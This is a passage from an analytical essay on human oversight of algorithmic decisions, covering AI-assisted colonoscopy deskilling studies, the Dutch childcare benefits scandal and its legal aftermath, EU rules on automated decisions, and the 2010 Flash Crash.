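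In the second period, doctors who had the software's help found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 22.4 per cent without it in the same months and 28.4 per cent before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that if using the software makes doctors worse without it, randomised trials exaggerate its benefit, because the same doctors often work both with and without it in those trials. But the figures would look much the same if the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find. Detection would then have fallen in both groups, and the software would have made up for part of the loss.

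Data from similar centres that had no software in those months would have helped separate the two explanations. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without the software, in random order.

### Replies and newer studies

In their letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose the term "skill reallocation" to describe how people practise part of a job less when a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to the other parts. A doctor who trusts the software to spot growths may take more care to bring every fold of the bowel into view. This becomes dangerous only if nobody has kept up the old skill when the software fails or is absent. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend separate statistics for performance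 with and without the software, and regular periods of work with it off, much as Bainbridge recommended running a plant by hand for part of every shift.

These are sensible precautions, but van de Sande and colleagues go too far when they say the Polish study shows reallocation already happening. Nobody measured whether the doctors had become better at anything else. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers describe their own work as "hypothesis-generating".

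Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked first without software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 millimetres or more.

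| Doctors | Before | With software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the software. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. When the analysis accounted for how many examinations each doctor contributed, the less experienced doctors were about where they had started. The margins of error are compatible with a small decline in both groups, but not one as large as in Poland. However, this comparison did not adjust for differences between patients. In the last phase, the less experienced doctors' patients were older and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences tend to raise the detection rate, so they could have hidden a decline.

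Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If the software makes people less attentive only while they expect its help, the effect would appear in Poland but not in Norway. This pattern fits a habit better than a loss of skill.

There are other possible reasons why the Norwegian study found no decline. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it, and removing it would then have had little effect. The study's measure also ignores polyps under 5 millimetres, which account for much of what such software adds. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed. A decline confined to the smallest growths could therefore have gone unnoticed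 in Norway. The three Norwegian phases also came in a fixed order, and the less experienced doctors reached the last one about a year and a half after the first. The general experience they gained over that time could have hidden a decline.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at a single centre that installed the software in half of its examination rooms. According to Pedersen and colleagues' summary, detection without the software did not decline, and doctors with high detection rates even learned faster. But doctors could have improved for many other reasons over three years.

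Bainbridge worried more about people who have never done the work by hand. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, conclude that doctors who learned colonoscopy with the software later performed better than those who had trained conventionally. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so its findings are far from conclusive. Together, these studies suggest that a rapid and lasting loss of skill is unlikely in experienced doctors. They don't show whether doctors are less attentive on days without the software, or how ten years of using it affects them.

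### Living with a system that gives no reasons

Experiments record whether doctors follow a suggestion but rarely what they do when they doubt it. The anthropologist Roanne van Voorst observed and interviewed medical staff in two Dutch and two Estonian hospitals. *Redefining intelligence* (van Voorst, 2025) describes a Dutch dermatologist who uses a program that estimates from a photograph how likely a mole is to be skin cancer. The program shows a percentage and a colour. It seldom misses a cancer but often raises false alarms, and the doctors know this from pilot studies.

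The program's designers expected its numbers and colours to guide the doctor clearly, but the dermatologist used them differently. When a mole came up with a high number in alarming red, he zoomed in on the photograph and said, "There's something off here". He wanted to see the patient in person before doing anything. He could not find out how the program had reached its result, so he went back to the evidence it had used and then looked for more. Neither he nor his colleagues could explain how they knew when to distrust a result. One doctor said it was not even a decision, because sometimes she was simply not satisfied with what the program had produced.

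Van Voorst calls this "collaborative tinkering". The term "tinkering" comes from earlier studies of how nurses and doctors constantly adjust rules and equipment to each patient. She argues that the software takes part in the adjusting, because doctors learn from its hits and false alarms while their feedback helps improve it. On this account, it makes little sense to ask whether the doctor or the program made the diagnosis.

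Her second case is a laboratory in Estonia, where a program searched large sets of blood data for patterns linked to rare diseases. The staff described themselves as its overseers, but she never saw anyone check a result. They started new articles and grant applications from its findings. When she asked the head of the department whether the program ever made mistakes, the head laughed and said, "This algorithm makes no mistakes!" None of the staff knew how it worked or what data it had learned from. Its programmer had built it with money from a pharmaceutical company that wanted it to detect diseases for which the company had or was developing treatments. The staff seemed to have forgotten this or never to have known it.

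From her account, the Dutch doctors did not seem to understand the inner workings of their program much better. But they had learned to judge moles before they had the program, they could examine the patient, and they often found out whether an alarm had been false. The Estonian staff had only the numbers on the screen, and there was too much data for anyone to check them by hand. Explanations from the software might not have helped much. Sánchez points out that the usual methods produce approximate explanations after the fact, and that different methods can explain the same result in contradictory ways.

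Van Voorst shows how doubt arises, but not whether the doubters were right. She did not count how often the dermatologists overruled the program or compare their decisions with later diagnoses. A feeling that something is off could reflect long experience with skin cancer, or just a dislike of the answer. Most of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did no better than chance when they overrode an algorithm. Van Voorst's observations in Estonia are also limited, because the laboratory let her attend only one short meeting about the program's results.

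The dermatologist's method also has a gap. He told her that his real work began when the program raised an alarm. That is a good way to catch false alarms, which were the errors he knew about. But a low percentage, shown in small figures beside the photograph, gave him no reason to zoom in or call the patient. If the program missed a cancer that also didn't look suspicious to him at first glance, nothing in this routine would make him look again.

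## Dutch childcare benefits and who answers for a reviewed decision

Officials at the Dutch tax authority reviewed applications for childcare benefit much as the dermatologist checked moles, looking hardest at those a program had flagged. From 2013, software gave applications a risk score, approved the low-scoring ones automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. Families stopped receiving money as soon as the software selected them, whereas a wrongly high score in breast screening only brings in a second radiologist.

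### How the model chose families

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. It pays in advance, before checking the claim, and later works out how much the family was entitled to. The family must repay any excess. Parents on low incomes can receive up to 96 per cent of their costs and those on high incomes a third, so poorer families have more to repay if something goes wrong.

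Paying first and checking later makes the system easy to abuse. In one notorious fraud, a gang brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Politicians had been pressing for tougher action since 2011, and this case added to the pressure, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

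Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs the software, known as the risk classification model, from government documents. The model scored each application on several dozen risk factors, adding one or more points for each factor the application met, depending on the factor's weight. The tax authority had developed the model from past applications, so a new one scored higher the more it resembled those that officials had classified as incorrect. Part of the model was self-learning, meaning it could change how it worked without a programmer's instructions.

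One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The government told Amnesty International that this did not make nationality a risk factor. That is hard to accept, since two otherwise identical applications would get different scores if only one applicant was a Dutch citizen.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found the tax authority's use of nationality in the model both unlawful and discriminatory. Nationality is somewhat relevant to the benefit, because foreigners can claim it only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, but the regulator concluded that the tax authority could have used personal data less intrusively.

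The reviewing official learned that an application had a high score, but not why. A radiologist who doubts a box on an X-ray can examine the spot inside it, but the Dutch official had only a file that the software had flagged as suspect, with no comparable detail to check. She could ask the parents for more evidence and could label them as fraudsters no matter how small their mistake was.

Parents who asked what was wrong with their application often got no answer. The model was only part of the reason, because an official who did not know what had raised a score could still have told a parent which document was missing.

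### What followed for families

Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes the case of Chermaine Leysner, who in 2012 was a social work student with three children under six. That year, the tax authority wrote to demand that she repay the childcare allowance she had received since 2008, a total of more than €100,000. The ordeal lasted nine years. She suffered from depression and burnout, which Politico attributes to the stress of the bill and her mother's cancer, and she separated from her children's father.

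The tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid a parent over a small mistake, such as forgetting to sign the contract with the childcare provider or paying her own share of the fees late or incompletely. A family that received €12,000 and paid €200 too little of its own share could have to repay the whole €12,000. According to the University of Antwerp, the average demand was between €27,500 and €30,000.

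A further rule made such debts harder to pay. If parents whom officials had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed without checking that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and did not let them repay in instalments. Amnesty International reports that the authority used this threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. Some families lost their homes because they could no longer pay the rent or the mortgage.

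### Which harm came from the model

The selection model and the recovery rules contributed to the harm in different ways. If the tax authority had picked applications at random and kept its recovery rules, it would have examined fewer foreign parents, but a family with a missing signature would still have faced the same ruinous bill. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only what a family had been overpaid, many of those selected would have faced a delay and a modest correction. That would still have been discrimination, but far fewer parents would have gone bankrupt.

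The model therefore helped determine who came under suspicion, while the law and the way officials applied it largely determined the consequences. Leysner's case shows why the two should be considered separately. The risk model cannot have started her troubles, because her letter arrived a year before the tax authority adopted it, yet her story appears in an article about the dangers of algorithms.

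An accurate tool can also do harm under such rules, because detecting more mistakes exposes more people to ruinous penalties for trivial ones. According to the University of Antwerp, the first large group of victims resulted from an algorithm that was separate from the risk-scoring model and extremely good at detecting mistakes.

The tax authority also had a financial reason to be harsh. It had to show that its new methods of detecting fraud paid for themselves, so it had an incentive to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were right. Amnesty International does not claim that the model caused all the harm. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, but that figure does not show how many the model had selected.

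Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that using nationality to search for organised fraud was also discriminatory, and switching off the model would not have stopped this practice.

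### How suspicion spread through the office

Caseworkers' suspicions and the software's flags also reinforced each other. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, examines the tax authority with methods engineers use to find hazards in complex industrial plants. It describes a monitoring list of people suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Once someone was on the list, risk models flagged any new signal about them and passed it to a caseworker. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years.

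Until 2019, these models were also trained and tested on data from the list, which created a feedback loop. A caseworker who saw a new warning about someone on the list could easily mistake it for independent confirmation, even though the warning might have been issued only because a colleague had suspected that person before.

Another fault came from a tick box rather than sophisticated software. In some files, a box called "1x1" was ticked to show that the case needed further assessment. Staff at the national debt collection centre had learned, wrongly, that the tick marked proven fraud, so they denied these people a personal payment plan. They believed that the human assessment meant to protect parents had already taken place, when it had not.

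Several divisions could also change the warnings in a central database, each by its own standards. Enbergs and colleagues report that caseworkers could not tell who had entered, changed or acted on a warning. So even a conscientious reviewer might not have known whom to ask about a warning.

### Who was held to account

In 2016 and 2017, four public bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. In 2017, the National Ombudsman found the tax authority's approach disproportionately harsh. In July of that year, the tax authority told the data protection regulator that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019, the director of its benefits division admitted that these statements had been incorrect or incomplete.

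A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 19,000 parents had received compensation, and others faced years of waiting. Amnesty International objects that the compensation scheme offered nothing specifically for discrimination.

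The data protection regulator later fined the finance minister €2.75 million as the person responsible for the tax authority, the trade magazine Computable reports. The fine was equivalent to about €65 for each parent who had come forward by mid-2021. Prosecutors did not open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, according to an article in the newspaper *Trouw* cited by Amnesty International. Amnesty also cites an article in *De Correspondent* with a headline about tens of thousands of victims but no perpetrators.

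Politicians thus took responsibility for the affair as a whole, but an individual mother still could not tell from this who had wronged her. The programmer had not sent the bill, the reviewer had not set the score, and the debt collector had relied on a ticked box. The state could pay her, but only a record of her own case could show which of these steps had gone wrong.

The Netherlands now has a public register of government algorithms, a measure Amnesty International had called for. One entry in the Algorithm Register describes software that helps officials track compensation for the affected parents and match them with new support schemes. In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

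### Advice that fits a stereotype

An official who reviews a score brings her own prejudices to the file. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested how this affects the use of advice. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants made an imaginary personnel decision after seeing a prediction. Some believed it came from an algorithm, others from a human expert.

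In the first experiment, 605 participants did not defer more to an algorithm than to an expert when other information contradicted the advice. The second, with 904 participants, confirmed this and also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about a group. Participants showed this tendency about as strongly with the expert's advice as with the algorithm's.

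The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare affair, then fresh in the news, had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because no comparable group of civil servants took part before the affair. The civil servants may also have differed from the earlier participants in other ways, such as their training.

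In the experiments, bad advice carried no more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. This matches the experiment in which wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether it came from software or a colleague. The experiments do not show that people judge well when an algorithm is wrong.

Selective adherence can produce unfair results even when the score is fair. Suppose software flags 100 applicants with Dutch names and 100 with foreign names, and 60 of the flags in each group are false alarms. If reviewers dismiss 40 of the false alarms in the first group but only 20 in the second, 20 innocent people with Dutch names and 40 with foreign names remain under suspicion. An audit of the software alone would find nothing wrong. In the Dutch affair the score was already biased, and a reviewer with the same prejudice would have been most inclined to believe it where it was unfair.

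### The right to a human decision

European law gives people some protection against decisions by machines, but much of that protection depends on whether a person took part in the decision. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions apply where a law authorises the decision, it is necessary for a contract, or the person has explicitly consented. All of these exceptions require safeguards, which in cases of consent or contract include the right to have a human step in and to contest the outcome.

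Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a rubber stamp counts as a human decision, an organisation can escape the rule by employing someone to click "approve". *Liable, but Not in Control*, an article in *Policy & Internet*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people merely rubber-stamp automated decisions. Its examples include border searches based on passenger records and the moderation of social media.

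In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores estimating how likely people are to pay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan, and SCHUFA would not fully explain the score. It argued that the bank had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only supplied information. If the court had accepted this argument, the applicant could not have got a full explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have had to give one and the bank had never seen the calculation.

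By the same reasoning, it would be hard to treat the Dutch score as only preparation for an official's decision, since a high score stopped the payments. But the judgment leaves open how much weight a score must carry to count as a decision itself. A bank that follows the score in every case clearly draws strongly on it, but it is less clear whether an official who departs from it in one case out of five does too. The share of departures isn't enough to decide this, because an official can agree with a score after examining the case carefully herself.

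The GDPR still covers a case when a human reviews it, though people may lose the specific protection that the law attaches to fully automated decisions. In the Dutch affair, officials reviewed the selected applications, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens still found that the tax authority had broken data protection law, including the GDPR after May 2018. The affair is therefore a counterexample to the view that human review removes a case from the GDPR altogether. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) comes close to that view when it suggests that decisions with some human involvement may have no protection under the GDPR.

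### What the AI Act expects of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) deals with the quality of human oversight for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

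The duties for benefits systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates.

Article 14 would have required the Dutch tax authority to show officials more than that a score was high, because they could hardly interpret the score correctly from that alone. But it would not have changed the rule that a missing signature could cost a family its entire childcare benefit. A well-informed reviewer could have cleared more parents of suspicion but would still have had to apply that rule to the rest.

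It is also uncertain whether knowing about automation bias protects people from it. In the experiments with doctors, even very experienced radiologists often went along with wrong suggestions. A rule can require a reviewer to know about the bias, but she cannot use that knowledge to identify which of the day's fifty scores is wrong.

### Green's objection and humanwashing

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that these policies can do harm. They assume that people can oversee algorithms, but Green thinks the evidence shows that people mostly cannot. He writes, as quoted by Wilson and colleagues, that the policies create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms". An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the official who checks the results, and if something goes wrong, it can blame that official for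 not catching it.

Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to present evidence that the planned form of human review works, before adopting it. The public could then examine the plan and reject it. For the Dutch model, this would have meant testing whether officials could spot wrongly selected families from a bare score and a file. The process might also have revealed the citizenship factor before the model selected anyone.

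*Humanwashing* extends the criticism to the language people use. The term, modelled on "greenwashing", means presenting a system as safe because there is a "human in the loop", without saying what that human does. Wilson and colleagues trace "human in the loop" to remotely operated machines, in which a sensor sends information to a human controller, who sends a command back to a motor, whose movement changes what the sensor picks up next. The controller is part of an actual loop and can stop the machine.

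An official who reviews an application is in a different position, because information reaches her from many places and her decision does not normally flow back to them. Friends also keep one another "in the loop" just by passing on news, so the phrase can suggest control where a person has only information. Wilson and colleagues would rather ask what the official can see, when she can step in, and whether stepping in has any effect.

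Those questions are useful because they quickly show the weakness of the Dutch review. The official could see a score but no reasons for it, she stepped in after payments had stopped, and her most powerful option was to declare fraud, which would make matters worse. But the claim that decision systems in use contain no loops goes too far. Wilson and colleagues accept that a machine that learns from human feedback forms a loop, but they consider such systems far from use in serious matters. Yet for years the Dutch monitoring list fed officials' suspicions back into risk models, forming a loop that circulated errors.

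Wilson and colleagues also explain the incentives for humanwashing. The EU planned an AI liability directive that would have left out many systems in which a person played a role. This encouraged companies to claim they had a human in the loop without giving details, until the EU withdrew the plan. *Humanwashing* is an argument about words and contains no data on what reviewers do at work. Wilson and colleagues say researchers should now study this.

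### The best case for human review

Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too general. Screeners in Allegheny County often caught scores that were too low, and judges in Dane County demanded bail unnecessarily less often than their tool would have. Both groups had information or aims that were not built into the software, and the authority to act on them.

A parent also needs a reviewer to look at her own case, which may include a fact that nobody anticipated when designing the form. An advance test can't do this because it measures how a system performs on average. If she can explain to an official that the signature is missing because the childcare centre closed, and the official can act on it, the review has protected her even if reviewers don't improve the average.

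Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) argue in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* that human discretion in automated systems is concentrated where it remains uncertain how the algorithm applies. They draw on the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a state-owned industrial monopoly with rules for almost everything. No rule could specify how to repair a broken machine, so the maintenance workers gained considerable power. Designers should look for such areas of uncertainty and make good use of them, because people there can correct errors that a rigid program cannot.

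The Dutch case limits this hopeful conclusion, because discretion helps the person concerned only if the official may use it in her favour. No official knew why a score was high. This uncertainty gave officials the power to call a parent a fraudster, while the strict rules left them little or no power to reduce her debt.

Green's alternative has a similar weakness. Institutional oversight depends on honest answers from the agency, and for nearly two years the Dutch regulator had an incorrect answer about nationality. A sensible policy would combine both approaches. Before adopting a tool, an agency would test whether its reviewers can catch errors. Afterwards, it would record each reviewer's first opinion, the tool's score and the final decision. It would also give the person concerned the reasons and a way to challenge them. If the reviewers catch no errors, the agency should stop presenting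 them as a safeguard.

### Air France 447 and the moral crumple zone

A reviewer may be blamed for a system she could barely influence. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, a person in this position absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

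One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure the aircraft's speed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot switched off, and the flight controls dropped into a mode that no longer prevented a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, while the captain was resting.

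One of the pilots pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, and the crew did not understand what was happening in time to recover. A stall warning sounded, but it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer treated the readings as invalid. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

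The pilots made grave mistakes. Elish argues that public accounts of the crash focused on those mistakes more than on the arrangement that had made them likely. Automation had left pilots with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, then returned control to them at the worst moment. Bainbridge had described this problem in 1983. "Pilot error" is a simpler explanation, though investigators did also examine the equipment and the training.

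The idea explains why adding a reviewer can make accountability worse. If a hospital gives a radiologist a minute per image and software that is usually right, she will miss some of its errors, and her name will be on the report. A fair inquiry would ask what she could see, how long she had, and who set that time limit.

Blame does not always fall on the person nearest the machine, though. Kentucky's judges seem to have used the recommendation to shield themselves from blame. In the Dutch affair, the cabinet resigned and the state paid compensation, but no reviewing official became publicly identified with the scandal. In the years before that, the parents took the blame. They had even less control over the system than the officials, and the tax authority treated its own suspicion as evidence of their guilt. Elish's idea was about operators, but it fits these parents rather well.

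The moral crumple zone is a warning about a common mistake in assigning blame. It is not a rule for deciding who should pay, or how to divide responsibility when the person nearest the machine really was careless.

### Making the pair liable

The lawyers Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner, in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* (2023), would let a court treat some associations of people and algorithms as a single actor when nobody can separate the person's contribution from the machine's. They draw on sociology, including theories of distributed agency. They want an injured person to be compensated even if she cannot say whether a human or an algorithm made the mistake.

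Beckers and Teubner illustrate the problem with a partly invented version of the Panama Papers, an investigation into secret offshore companies. Software sorts a huge number of documents and selects the relevant ones, and journalists check the results and write the story. The software works as intended and the journalists are careful, yet the story accuses an innocent company. They argue that nobody is liable under current law because each contribution looks correct on its own.

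A court would first ask whether a simpler rule applies. A user who delegates a task to an algorithm should be liable if the algorithm makes a wrongful decision that its programmers could not have foreseen, much as an employer is liable for an employee. The court would consider the people and machines as a whole only if that rule did not fit. It would then have to find that they had worked together so closely that nobody could attribute the decision to either, that the decision was unlawful, and that it had caused the damage.

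The court would first attribute the wrongful act to the association, without tracing each contribution. Since the association has no money of its own, the court would then pass liability on to those behind it, such as the producer, the programmers and the human members. The injured person would normally sue the producer, who could recover part of the money from the others. Each member's share would depend on how much it profited from the association and how much control it had.

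This proposal would help a patient whose radiologist missed a tumour in the right lung while software was drawing the radiologist's attention to the left. The patient would not have to prove that the tumour would have been found without the software, which she could not do. The radiologist would not automatically take the blame either, because most of the cost would fall on those with more control and more profit.

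But the patient would still have to show that the decision was unlawful. A missed tumour is not necessarily a wrong, since careful doctors miss some, whereas a false accusation in a newspaper can be a wrong in itself. A court would need a standard for how well a doctor and her software should perform together, and Beckers and Teubner do not offer one. It also seems odd to make the producer pay first when the hospital caused the problem by allowing only a minute per image. The producer could reclaim a share, but only after a second dispute about who had controlled what.

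The proposal would be less necessary if hospitals documented each case as the clinical studies of synergy did, because a court could then often see whether the doctor had the right answer before the software changed her mind. But if the software's box was there from the start, the court still could not see what she would have noticed without the software.

The Dutch affair fits the conditions for collective liability poorly. Software selected families, officials applied the label of fraud, and the recovery rules produced the debts, so the contributions are easier to separate than in the newspaper example. Some of the worst demands also followed from a strict reading of the law, which makes it harder to call them unlawful. Beckers and Teubner developed their rules for private companies and say that lawyers would have to adapt them for the state. Even then, the rules would add little for a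 parent like Leysner, who already knew whom to sue because the same state ran the software and employed the officials. She needed an explanation she could contest and an official with the power to reduce the bill.

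## The 2010 Flash Crash and groups of people and algorithms

Unlike the Dutch benefits system, a financial market has nobody in charge of all the people and programs in it. Thousands of firms and individuals trade by hand or through programs, and their combined orders set the price. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as fast. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index of large companies was down 998.5 points, or more than 9 per cent. In *High-frequency Trading, Algorithmic Finance, and the Flash Crash*, Borch (2016) equates this fall to around a trillion dollars.

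### A program that sold faster as trading grew

The sudden fall began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis to protect themselves against a general decline. Traders were already nervous that day about European government debt, and buyers were becoming scarce. Buy orders were waiting for about 100,000 contracts in the morning but for fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an official of the SEC, which regulates share trading.

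| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company's program began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:40 | Buy orders for only about 15,000 contracts were left |
| 2:41 | The steepest part of the fall began |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders were down to about 1,000 contracts, and the exchange's software paused trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and the E-mini soon began to recover |
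| 2:47:54 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent |
| 2:51 | The fund's program finished selling |
| 3:00 | Most shares had largely recovered |
| 3:08 | The E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop |

The official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010); the CFTC regulates futures. The passages quoted by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, describe how the fund's program worked. It aimed at a fixed share of recent trading:

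contracts to sell per minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute

The program sold more when trading volume rose, with no price limit and no minimum duration. This rule makes sense if heavy trading means that many people want to buy. But when traders buy contracts and quickly resell them, each resale adds to the volume even if nobody new wants to keep the contracts. The program then sells more, which gives the traders more contracts to resell.

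On the three previous days, about 2.4 million contracts changed hands per day, or roughly 5,900 a minute. At that volume, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and needed more than two hours to finish, but it finished in 19 minutes.

### The high-frequency traders

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the buyer's and seller's accounts. They searched more than 15,000 accounts for those that bought and sold throughout the day but never held much. They classed the 16 busiest of these as high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, as market makers. Before the crash, the 16 high-frequency traders accounted for about a third of all trading.

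Together, the 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never more than 1,500. But in the minutes before the crash, investors reducing their positions for the day sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors building up theirs bought. Other traders bought most of this surplus and probably sold shares at the same time to profit from small price differences between futures and shares. This spread the selling pressure from futures to shares.

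Kirilenko and colleagues then compared each second's change in holdings with the change in price. The high-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, and this pattern was the same during the crash as on the days before. The market makers usually did the opposite, but their pattern changed during the crash.

The high-frequency traders could still do harm without changing their behaviour. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, taking whatever price the remaining buyers offered, and the price dropped further. A sale of this size would hardly have mattered that morning, when there were buy orders for 100,000 contracts. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of everyone else. The records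 contain only completed trades, so they cannot show whether these firms had also withdrawn offers to buy.

### Why buyers withdrew

Over the summer of 2010, teams of SEC staff interviewed traders, brokers and exchanges for several hours each. Berman had expected to hear about technical problems between exchanges. Instead, firms said that they had pulled back because prices were moving too fast and they were reaching their own limits on risk and losses. They also did not know whether the prices on their screens were real. They could not trade on faulty data, and they were not sure they wanted to trade even if the data were correct.

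Some firms' systems stopped trading automatically, and at others people decided to stop. Those people were in much the same position as Bainbridge's operators, who could not follow the computer they had to check. Stopping was a sensible precaution for each firm, but every firm that withdrew left fewer buyers, which made prices stranger and gave the remaining firms more reason to doubt them.

Shares in Procter & Gamble, the household goods maker, were down 23 per cent one minute and 36 per cent the next. Almost 500,000 shares changed hands in the worse minute. Berman marvelled that buyers across the whole market could not come up with $25 million for the shares at a 23 per cent discount. The shares then rose by more than 25 per cent in five minutes, so anyone who had distrusted the price on the screen enough to buy would have made a large profit.

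### The five-second pause

The exchange's software was designed to interrupt cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate on behalf of the exchange, said that the price fell by 12.75 points, or about 1 per cent, in the half second before the software paused trading. During the five-second pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. An auction then set a new starting price.

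CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. It has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports its claim. The fund's program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell after the pause and sold them in roughly six minutes, faster than before, while the price was rising. Five seconds is hardly enough for a person to think, but it gave slower traders time to place an order before the price moved again, and the auction brought those orders together. We cannot tell from one episode whether buyers would have returned without the pause.

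The pause applied only to futures. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rules, but orders then went to other exchanges that could have fewer buyers, as CME Group describes. Procter & Gamble and Accenture therefore reached their lowest prices after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40. Many of the orders came from small investors. The exchanges later cancelled a large proportion of the trades made at absurd prices.

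Berman concluded that firms and exchanges should pause trading at the same time. If one firm or exchange stops while others continue, sellers remain but many buyers disappear. Within months, the SEC approved a trial in which all exchanges would pause trading in a share that moved by 10 per cent or more in five minutes.

### Disputes over the cause

CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). Others have put more weight on particular suspects.

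The fund's sale is the obvious explanation for the crash. Nanex, a market-data firm, argued that the fund never sold at the prices buyers were already offering and only waited for buyers to come to it. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the fund's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price (Kirilenko and colleagues report both views). This counts against Nanex's claim, but the sale can't be the whole explanation, since the fund's selling program did no visible damage when it sold even faster after the trading pause. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs of abnormal trading in the hours before the crash, which suggests that the market was already fragile.

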